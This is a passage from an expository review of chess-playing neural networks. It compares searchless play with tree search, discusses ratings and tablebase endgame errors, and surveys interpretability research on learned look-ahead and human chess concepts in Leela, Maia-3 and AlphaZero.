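| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | no prior | 2299 | not tested |

In the "highest value" column, AlphaZero and Leela try each legal move, evaluate the resulting position with the value head and play the move with the highest value. Researchers usually count this as searchless play, but it looks one move ahead and takes 20 or 30 evaluations instead of one. (The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues also needs one evaluation per legal move.) Choosing by value beat choosing by prior for every network that can do both. For AlphaZero, it accounted for 215 of the 693 points that separate the bare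 prior from a 400-simulation search, and for Leela, 126 of 566. So a fifth to a third of the apparent benefit of search came from evaluating each move once with the value head.

The current Chessformer, Leela's transformer network, has the strongest prior in the table. Playing its top move without search, it outscored the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues while using about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. That transformer was 412 points weaker than its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move. The two groups' ratings for a convolutional Leela network differ by almost 200 points on nominally the same scale. They may have tested different networks, but the discrepancy is a reason not to give much weight to small rating differences between tournaments.

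Puzzle scores no longer distinguish these networks well. Chessformer solves 93.5 per cent of the 10,000-puzzle set when it chooses moves by prior and 97.2 per cent when it chooses them by value. Miłosz and colleagues also found that training can raise a network's puzzle score while its playing strength falls.

A Leela prior might be weaker than it could be because the network learned to predict a search rather than to choose moves without one. Miłosz and colleagues tested this by training Chessformer further on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it for the results. Their highest-rated version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 rating points, and they caution that picking the best of many runs inflates the figure. The small gain suggests that the training target is not what holds the prior back, though the extra training lasted only 2,000 steps.

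### The "grandmaster" label

Ruoss and colleagues describe their largest transformer as playing at grandmaster level. They base this on blitz games on Lichess, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The transformer's Lichess rating was 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. The second rating is also used to set the tournament scale.

The same agent is rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against programs, a gap of 596 points. If both ratings were on one scale, a player with the higher rating would score about 97 per cent against a player with the lower one. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, humans tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on, and the transformer sometimes fails to finish off a won game. Second, few people on Lichess play against programs, so the two groups' ratings may no longer be comparable. Third, the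 transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do. The first and third would be weaknesses in the agent, while the second would be a fault in the rating scale. The published results don't show how much each contributes.

Miłosz and colleagues think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence and use "master" instead. They point out that online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings for equally strong players, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, where players have hours. The only other result against a human that they know of is from a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Ruoss and colleagues partly agree, writing that the claim currently holds only against human opponents.

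The objection is a good one. Blitz limits how much humans can calculate, which is no handicap to a network that doesn't calculate, so it is probably the format that most favors searchless play. Also, when the agent's five best moves all had predicted win percentages above 99, the program checked them with Stockfish and played the one Stockfish rated highest. This helped the agent finish games, a known weakness, but could not have won it a good position. The results still support the narrower claim that a network with almost no search can compete with very strong humans in online blitz.

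### Leela's endgames against perfect play

The tablebases allow a comparison that doesn't depend on any pool of opponents. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Haque (2021) checked Leela's moves in every position of six four-piece endgames and in a 1 per cent sample of one five-piece endgame (king, queen and rook against king and queen). Haque left out positions where every legal move leads to the same result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that kept the win but made no progress towards it counted as correct.

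The thesis compared a fully trained network with a weak one saved after only 60 updates, starting from random play. The percentages for the weak network are calculated from Haque's counts.

| Simulations per move | Four pieces, weak network | Four pieces, strong network | Five pieces, strong network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (highest prior) | 10.0% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.003% | 0.086% |
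| 800 | 0.56% | 0.001% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With the strong network, 400 simulations removed more than 98 per cent of the prior's mistakes in the four-piece endgames and about 95 per cent in the five-piece one. Mistake rates this low can still matter over a whole game. In the five-piece sample, the prior threw away 1.14 per cent of the wins. At that rate, a player who had to find 40 winning moves in a row would slip at least once in about 37 per cent of attempts. With 400 simulations per move the figure drops to under 2 per cent. (This treats the moves as independent and the sample as typical of real endings, and neither is quite true.)

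The prior and the search also failed on different positions. Haque grouped the positions by the number of moves to checkmate. The prior made more mistakes at distances with few positions, even when the win was short and easy. One likely reason is that the network had seen few such positions in training, but Haque didn't examine the training games. The search solved the short wins whatever the prior was, and its remaining mistakes were in positions where mate was many moves away.

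In a few positions the prior was right and the search replaced its choice with a mistake. In one, each side had a king and a pawn. The prior gave 35.6 per cent to the winning pawn move and 34.8 per cent to a king move that only draws. The value head rated the position after the king move slightly higher, and the search ranked that move first for more than 2,000 simulations. The pawn move took the lead at about 2,700, once the search had looked past the promotion of both pawns to queens and reached positions that the value head correctly rated as won. In a position from the five-piece endgame, the search chose the right move for its first 36 simulations and then a wrong one until about 80,000. The longer a search runs, the more it relies on the value head, so if the value head misjudges a whole branch, the search can keep choosing a wrong move for thousands of simulations.

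These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate Leela's move to transformers.

### How much of the strength is in the prior?

Elo ratings have no natural zero, and the gain from search depends on the network, the game and the budget, so a program's strength can't be divided into a percentage for the prior and a percentage for the search. In chess, a few hundred simulations added roughly 570 to 800 Elo points to the priors tested here, enough to score at least 96 per cent against the same network without search. In Go, 512 playouts added about 1,760 points. A good prior is enough for strong online blitz chess or for Go at the level of a weak professional, but these programs need search to reach superhuman strength.

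Search depends just as much on a good network. In Haque's four-piece endgames, the strong network without search had a lower error rate than the weak network with 1,600 simulations (0.23 per cent against 0.39), although the weak network with search did better in two of the six endgames. Braun trained a network about a thirteenth the size of its teacher, and it needed 850 simulations per move to match the teacher with 64.

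It is less clear whether a better network keeps its lead as both sides search more. Another of Braun's small networks was 176 points weaker than its teacher when each had 25 simulations and 258 points weaker when each had 250. Wang and colleagues found that the gaps between KataGo networks stayed about the same across search budgets. In Leela the gap seems to shrink. Chessformer's prior is 278 points stronger than the convolutional network's, but Monroe and colleagues report a gain of just over 100 points in the full engine with normal thinking time. Braun's searches were far shorter than the full engine's, so perhaps a better network helps a short search most and a long search can make up for some of a worse network's errors. Frequent draws between top engines would also narrow the gap.

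Braun attributes the widening lead to the teacher's better prior, but the teacher's value head was better too. Every comparison between searchless play and full search has the same problem, because full search uses the value head as well as look-ahead. Isolating the prior's contribution would require running the same search twice with the same value head, once with the network's priors and once with equal priors for all legal moves. None of these studies reports that experiment.

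## Does the network look ahead before it states a preference?

"Searchless" play means only that no search runs outside the network. A single pass takes the position through many layers (15 in the Leela network that most of these experiments use), and those layers could in principle work out some future moves before the policy head produces its priors. There is good evidence that Leela's network does this in some sharp tactical positions, but little evidence that it carries out anything like a general search.

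### Pattern recognition and look-ahead

A network that relied on pattern recognition would have learned which features of the current position go with which moves. For example, a knight move that attacks the king and queen at once is usually good, so the network could give it a high prior from the geometry alone. A network that looked ahead would also work out possible later moves and use them to set the prior of the next move.

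A puzzle in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference. White gives check by moving a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Researchers in this area number both players' moves in one sequence, so the rook move is the third.

If the network looks ahead, some part of its internal state should represent the rook's move to h4 while the network is still scoring the knight move. Corrupting that part should lower the knight move's prior. The same mechanism should work in many kinds of positions, including combinations that never appeared in training. If the network only recognizes patterns, it should fail on combinations unlike those it trained on.

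The two explanations are hard to tell apart. The knight sacrifice works only if the rook can reach h4 and no black piece guards that square, so a good pattern recognizer would also have to check both conditions. Corrupting its information about h4 would therefore lower the knight move's prior too.

### Puzzles that a weak network fails

Jenner's team wanted positions where look-ahead would be especially useful, so they ran a tiny Leela network (390,000 parameters) on 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They discarded a puzzle as too easy if the tiny network gave any of the moves the solver has to find a probability above 10 per cent. They required the full network (109 million parameters) to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that each puzzle had one clear line.

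About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, passed the filter. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The results therefore apply to difficult combinations that the network solves, most of them sacrifices, and don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions.

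### Patching the third move's square

Leela's transformer keeps a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates every list at each layer. Components called attention heads pass information from one square to another. At the end, the policy head scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

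They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made an altered copy by adding or removing a pawn or moving one piece. They chose a change that cut the full network's probability for the original solution to below 10 per cent but hardly affected the tiny network's output. Such a change tends to matter for a reason that simple heuristics miss. They then ran the full network on the original puzzle but, at one layer, replaced the list of numbers for one square with the list from the altered copy. If the solution's probability fell, that square held information that the network needed at that layer.

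They measured the fall in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the solution's probability. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that remained after also excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move. Those maximums averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

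The altered square mattered most in the early layers, the third move's landing square stood out in the middle layers, and the first move's landing square mattered most in the late layers. This order is consistent with the network computing the rook move and then using it to score the knight move.

The opponent's reply did not show up in the same way, even in puzzles where it had its own landing square. The team doesn't know why. The replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much calculation, or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the solver's first move look any worse.

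### How the information gets back to the first move

Each attention head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that determine how much information passes between each pair of squares. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

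Setting that one weight to zero reduced the solution's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. That is a large effect for one of about 1.5 million attention weights, though in most puzzles it was smaller. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero, all at once, had much less effect. But in the 17 per cent of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, those other weights together mattered more. So L12H12 can't be the network's only way of using future moves.

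A second experiment, which had a broader effect, involved 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. In puzzles longer than three moves, the team took the heads for the piece that makes the third move (the rook heads for a rook, for instance) and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where it would land. This reduced the solution's log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet. This is harder to explain by narrow memorized patterns, because the network uses the same heads in many different positions.

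The team also trained a probe, a small model that predicts the third move from the network's internal state. They trained it on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Given the first move's landing square, it identified the third move's landing square correctly 92 per cent of the time at layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was correct only 15 per cent of the time, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and a network that only recognized three-move patterns might well contain information about the third move too. The patching and blocking experiments are therefore stronger evidence of look-ahead.

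### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran similar tests on the same network for the fifth and seventh moves, the solver's third and fourth turns. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The label 112 means the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, and the third move lands on a different one. In 123, all three moves land on different squares.

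Head L12H12 had a large effect in 112 puzzles, especially those ending in checkmate, but in 123 puzzles no single head stood out. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in some longer puzzles without a checkmate.

The fifth move's landing square also mattered in some types of puzzle. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent twice captures on the square the solver has just moved to, and the solver then moves elsewhere. It almost disappeared in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The same pattern held for the third move, with a strong effect in 112 puzzles and a weak one in 122. This suggests that the network reuses some of the same mechanisms at different depths.

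The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. In the 2,200 longer puzzles, patching its landing square had a small effect, and a probe could read the square from the trained network only slightly better than from one with random weights. Cruz suggests that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The mate in Plaskett's puzzle would be far beyond that limit. Cruz also acknowledges that these methods can't establish whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

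### The case for multi-move patterns

The pseudonymous contributor p.b. to the forum LessWrong argued in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (September 2024) that pattern matching was the more likely explanation. According to p.b., all the evidence from Jenner's team is consistent with a network that has learned patterns several moves long.

In the knight sacrifice, the network might first learn that a knight move to g6 often works when the black king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can get to the h-file. With more training it would learn that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. The finished pattern covers all three moves, but the network has to learn each exception from training. If no training game included the bishop's block, a network that relied on patterns would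 still recommend the sacrifice, while one that looked ahead would find the block.

To test this, p.b. used chess compositions, which are invented puzzles that often look quite unlike positions from games. The final set had 1,895 positions, each with exactly one winning move. The test relied on the value head, which estimates the probability of winning. If the network chooses the right move because it has found a forced win, that estimate should be high.

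The policy head picked the winning move in slightly more than half of the positions. But the value head gave White an average winning probability of only about 40 per cent in the forced mates the network solved, compared with about 30 per cent in those it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to nearly zero even though the policy head had picked the winning move. The network also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, whereas people and search programs generally find longer mates harder. The post concludes that deliberate calculation may help occasionally but can't account for a substantial part of the network's success.

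One of the look-ahead paper's authors replied in the comments that these compositions are probably too hard to be a good test. The network may get many first moves right because they look natural, without finding why they work. The look-ahead team had used the tiny network to remove puzzles of that kind. The author also doubted that a sharp boundary separates pattern recognition from calculation. Leela's network is somewhere between a table that lists a move for every position and a brute-force search with no heuristics, and it has some mechanisms for future moves that work across a broad range of positions. The author agreed that look-ahead might account for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

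The reply explains how the policy head could be right when the value head's estimate didn't reflect the win, but it explains the short mates less well. A mate in two takes only three half-moves, well within the range that Cruz studied, yet the estimated winning probability was about the same for short mates as for long ones. If the network could reliably follow any short forced line to the end, the value head should have rated those positions much higher. The compositions are therefore good evidence against a general ability to calculate, but they don't rule out look-ahead in the game-like tactics that Jenner's team selected.

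The two sides also discussed a thought experiment in which a network trains on both moves and forced mates, but one tactical motif is missing from its examples of forced mates. A network that looks ahead could still predict the mate by following the moves it knows and checking the final position, while one that relies on patterns should fail because it had no examples of that motif leading to mate. The look-ahead author expected even this test to be ambiguous. The move and mate predictions would share most of the network, so the mate prediction might be right for a narrow motif even without look-ahead.

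### Look-ahead along one line and search among several

Even if the network looks ahead, it may not search. Jenner and colleagues use "look-ahead" for working out future moves along a single line, and "search" for comparing several lines. A network could look ahead without searching if it followed one promising line and, when that line failed, fell back on a move that looked safe. Each of their puzzles has one clear line, so the puzzles can't show whether the network also compares several.

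Cruz looked for positions with two good lines. The network had to give each first move a prior of at least 30 per cent and be at least 70 per cent confident about each later move. Only about 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles met these and the other conditions, and the groups in the published results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line, so the network carries information about both lines at once.

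This result isn't yet evidence that the network compares the two lines. The priors add up to one, so lowering the score of one leading move raises the probability of the other. The same result would appear if the network scored the lines separately and compared them only in the last step, when it converts scores into probabilities.

The most detailed evidence on this point comes from Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied BT4, a newer Leela transformer. Single numbers inside such a network are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated calculations. The team therefore trained a substitute for every layer that breaks its work into simpler parts, called features. For a layer that processes each square separately, with input x, the substitute calculates

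z = TopK(Wx + b)

where W and b come from training, and TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each number that survives is the strength of one feature, and a weighted sum of the features approximates the layer's original output. The substitutes for attention layers also record which squares each feature drew its information from.

The team then removed the features one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the probability of a given move. The most influential features make up the move's pathway. For many positions, the team compared the 100 most influential features for the network's first choice with the 100 for its second. The overlap in the table is the number of features the two sets share, divided by the total number of distinct features across both. The last column converts the overlap into an approximate number of shared features.

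| Positions | Overlap | Shared features per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| First choice far ahead of second | 1.63% | 3 |
| First and second choices close | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features picked at random | 0.17% | less than 1 |

The pathways also had little effect on each other. In positions where the first choice was far ahead, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1 per cent on average, and those in the other move's pathway by 1.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. This fits the design of the policy head, which scores each move from the two squares where it starts and ends. Lin and colleagues also found that the influential features are concentrated on those two squares in the later layers.

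Largely separate pathways make it more likely that Cruz's two lines compete mainly in the last step. That would be very different from MCTS, where the value of one line determines how much the program searches another. But separate pathways don't rule out every kind of search, because a network could in principle follow several lines in parallel and then choose the best.

To look ahead properly, the network would also have to compare the opponent's possible replies, as minimax does. Neither Jenner's puzzles nor Cruz's can show whether it does this, because the selection rules favoured positions with one expected reply. Lin's measurements don't show this either, because they compare pathways for different first moves.

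### A mate in one in second place

Lin and colleagues also analyse a position in which White's queen can checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move 28.8 per cent. It gave 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture on g7 that only gives check, and 26.1 per cent to a queen capture on d7.

The network had much of the information it needed. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and three attention features carry information from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the mate's probability from 28.8 to 23.4 per cent. The mate also depends on a knight on g7, which blocks a black rook's path to h7. A feature that marks the squares an enemy rook covers was correctly active on g7 and not on h7. When the team copied it to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn there, the mate's probability fell to 9.3 per cent.

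White's own pawn on g2 seems to have lowered the mate's probability, though it plays no part in the mate. When the team took the pawn off the board, the mate's probability rose to 91.7 per cent and the pawn capture's fell to 0.3 per cent. Removing only the feature that detects the pawn, while leaving the pawn on the board, raised the mate's probability to 90.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues think the network overrated White's defensive position. The g2 pawn protects the queen on h3, and without it the queen would need to move more urgently. The pawn also affects how exposed White is to rook checks.

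The experiments give stronger evidence that the pawn matters than of why it matters. Removing the pawn-detecting feature raised the probability of the mate by about 62 percentage points. Changing a feature linked to queen exchanges, which the team thinks is part of the explanation, raised it by only 3.6. Changing a feature for rook checks lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Both effects are in the expected direction, but they leave most of the change unexplained. The need to move the queen can't fully explain it either, because the queen capture on d7 would also move the queen, and its probability fell from 26.1 per cent to 0.3.

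A program that tried every legal move and checked the rules would find this mate immediately. So would Leela's full search, since a move with a prior of 28.8 per cent gets a visit almost at once. If the network ran a general procedure like these inside a single pass, a mate in one should be the easiest case. The other two moves may also win, in which case choosing one of them would do little harm. Even so, the large effect of an irrelevant pawn looks more like a balance of learned considerations than the result of calculating one move ahead.

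This evidence comes from one position and one network, and the substitute layers only approximate the originals. Lin's team also found a position where BT4 did seem to use a future move in the way Jenner's team had described, so the same kind of network can apparently look ahead in one position and overlook an immediate checkmate in another.

### Do stronger players' moves need deeper layers?

Researchers can also study this question with Maia-3, because they can change its rating input without changing its weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026) uses this to measure where in the network the important calculations happen as the rating input rises.

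The version Litman tested has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. For a given move, Litman removed each head in turn and recorded how much the move's score changed. Litman then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of those changes, to get a "centre of mass". If it is 3, for instance, the heads that matter most are around layer 3. Litman repeated this for ratings from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100.

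The first tests used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. The centre of mass moved deeper at every step for all four piece types. The total shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. More than half of the shift for knight forks came between 700 and 1100.

The centre of mass also moved deeper for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, although their probabilities fell as the rating rose. This suggests that the shift doesn't only reflect the network's growing confidence in a good move. The centre of mass moved deeper even for quiet moves with no tactical purpose. With a second method, which doesn't remove any heads, a fork's score also approached its final level later in the network at higher ratings.

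The shift to deeper layers when the network imitates stronger players does not necessarily mean that it looks further ahead, although Litman points out that human players do plan further ahead as they improve. If deeper layers corresponded to later moves, longer combinations should show a larger shift. Litman measured how much further the solution of a puzzle shifted than the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, which are too close to tell apart. For sacrifices, it was indistinguishable from zero. In Leela, by contrast, Jenner's team found the strongest signs of look-ahead in puzzles that mostly involve sacrifices. The networks and methods differ, but Litman's measure doesn't seem to detect the same thing.

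The changes in individual heads suggest that at higher ratings the network may instead be relying more on specialized recognition of knight forks, without calculating any further ahead. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they accounted for about 30 per cent of the total effect. The attention of one of these deeper heads closely follows the way a knight moves, often linking a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could attack both it and another piece.

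## Can the preferences be explained in human concepts?

The knight-fork heads in Maia-3 have a function that any chess player could name. If the rest of a network worked that way, researchers could explain a high prior in ordinary chess terms, such as an exposed king or a strong square for a knight. They usually look for such concepts with concept probes, which work like the probe that Jenner's team used to find the third move. Researchers have used probes to find many human concepts in chess networks, but a network may not use a concept that a probe detects.

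### How a concept probe works

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. One such concept is 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. Another, mobility, scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took its broader concepts from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8 and programmed 116 more, including ones for forks, pins and open files.

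AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and after each one 16,384 numbers represent the position. To probe a layer, the team ran the network on up to 100,000 positions from human games and fitted the formula

ĉ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

where the z's are the layer's numbers and ĉ is the probe's estimate of the concept. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to bring ĉ close to the true value, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The network itself doesn't change. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the same sum into a probability.

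The team then scored each probe on positions it had not been trained on. For a concept with a range of values, the score was r², which compares the probe's squared error with that of always guessing the average. If the probe's error is a quarter as large, r² is 0.75. For a yes-or-no concept, half the test positions had the concept, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The team rescaled accuracy so that 50 per cent counts as 0 and 100 per cent as 1.

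The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network.

### What probes found in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues repeated this for every layer at many points in a training run of a million steps. Most concepts were hard to read from the raw input or the untrained network, but many became much easier to read after about 32,000 steps. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off after about layer 10. A second training run gave similar results.

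The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports results for individual concepts. Stockfish's total score for the position began to be readable after 16,000 training steps, and by 64,000 steps a probe at layer 10 could predict it with an r² above 0.75. Some concepts never became readable, and a disproportionate number of those involved pawns.

One of the concepts was whether the opponent could give checkmate in a single move. The probe's accuracy on this rose throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead. Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance, by contrast, were easiest to read at an early layer and much harder to read after that, so a probe of the last layer alone would have missed them. The later layers may discard this information once they have used it, or store it in a form that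 a simple weighted sum can't recover.

The team also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the estimate was too favorable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for the capture, because its search plays out exchanges before scoring the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

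A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to test, so the team also broke down each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. One pattern in layer 3 counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move, remain unexplained.

### Recovering the piece values

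To connect concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues reversed the procedure and tried to predict the value head's estimate from the concepts. They began with material alone:

v̂ = tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)

Here d_P is the player's number of pawns minus the opponent's, and the other d's are the same difference for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1, the range of the value head. Suppose the fit gave pawns a weight of 0.1 and rooks 0.5. With b at zero, the result would be 0.10 for a player who is one pawn ahead and 0.46 for a player who is one rook ahead. The ratio of the weights would make a rook worth five pawns.

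After about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights had moved close to the values beginners usually learn, which are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero was given no piece values in training, so it must have learned them from the results of its own games.

The team then repeated this kind of fit with six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. The network's opening priors also changed quickly between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

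Kramnik's assessment agrees with this order. Before seeing these measurements, he looked at samples of 100 games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it evaluated material incorrectly. He thought the 64,000-step version's main advantage over the 32,000-step version was that it handled king safety better.

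However, the fits describe the value head, and no comparable fit exists for the priors. Both heads take their input from layer 20, so even a perfect probe of that layer can't show whether a concept affects the choice of move, the estimate of the result, or neither. The formula also only summarizes how the value head's output varies with the concepts, and the network may calculate that output quite differently.

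### Present but not necessarily used

In the Reykjavík University doctoral thesis *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) tested whether probe results measure how important a concept is to the program's evaluation. The two were only moderately correlated. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would mean that probe accuracy accounts for only a quarter of the variation in importance. Ranking concepts by probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of them matter most.

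A claim that a network uses a concept needs several controls. The easiest is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, because even a random network turns the board into thousands of new numbers, and a probe can sometimes extract a concept from them. Jenner's team included this control in their look-ahead study, and McGrath and colleagues also had it because they first measured their network before training. McGrath and colleagues also probed the raw input and trained probes on random labels. The random-label probes scored zero everywhere.

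None of these controls rules out a confounder, something that tends to occur together with the concept. Suppose a probe seems to detect open files, which are columns with no pawns. It might instead be detecting how many pawns the players have exchanged, because positions with fewer pawns have more open files. Testing the probe on more positions from ordinary games wouldn't expose the mistake, because the two also occur together there. The test needs positions from outside the training distribution, where they don't.

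Researchers must change a concept to show that it affects a network's output, but in chess it is hard to change one concept at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king to check, so the experiment would change at least two concepts. Researchers can instead alter the numbers inside the network that seem to encode the concept, without changing the board. But this can put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its output may then mean very little.

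### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All of these probes start from concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's search to look for concepts that people might not have. In each position, they compared the line that the search preferred with lines that it had rejected. They left out pairs with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between those lines may have been arbitrary.

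They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in one layer's numbers. If the chosen line makes more use of the concept, its positions should score higher in that direction than those in the rejected line. For each concept they solved

minimize ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's numbers after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries, and minimizing it keeps most of them at zero. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so the calculation needs some further requirement, such as a minimum margin.) For a concept that the program is trying to avoid, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

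Suppose a layer had only two numbers per position. In the chosen line they are (3, 5) and then (4, 2), and in the rejected line (1, 5) and then (2, 6). The direction (1, 0) gives the chosen line the higher score at both steps, 3 against 1 and 4 against 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at the second step, where 2 is less than 6. A real layer has thousands of numbers and each line has only a few moves, so some direction will nearly always fit, and many that fit will be meaningless. Schut and colleagues reduced this problem by adding rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, and then filtered the results.

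One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The team found other positions that fitted the same vector and used them to train a second network that didn't already have the concept. If the concept was useful, the second network should have improved faster at such positions. A random vector should have produced no improvement.

The other filter tested novelty by comparing the network's internal numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games with those for positions from grandmaster games. The team kept a concept only if it contained information specific to AlphaZero's games. They searched for concepts in layer 19 and a layer of the policy head, where AlphaZero's games produced a wider variety of internal states than human games did. This is a fairly indirect test of novelty, because a concept could pass if grandmasters rarely reach the positions where it applies, even if they would understand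 it at once.

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that the teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving fewer than two in a hundred.

In one published example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack with a rook capture on h5. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues say it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it. It is therefore a human concept only in that people may be able to learn it from examples.

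To test whether people could learn the concepts, the team worked with four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The grandmasters looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. The results suggest they chose AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards, and their comments suggest they understood its plans.

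Four grandmasters are too few to establish much. If each was equally likely to do better or worse, all four would improve by luck one time in 16. They may also have got used to the kind of position that the method selects, without learning any particular concept. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would help to separate these two explanations. The study measured agreement with AlphaZero in selected positions, so it doesn't show whether the grandmasters became stronger players.

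The method explains the program's preference after search rather than the network's prior, because it starts from lines that the search chose or rejected. A move that the search chose might have had a low prior.

### Concepts in shuffled chess

Chess960 is a natural source of positions outside the usual training distribution. It follows the ordinary rules but shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start, so memorized openings are useless but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* to test the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformers.

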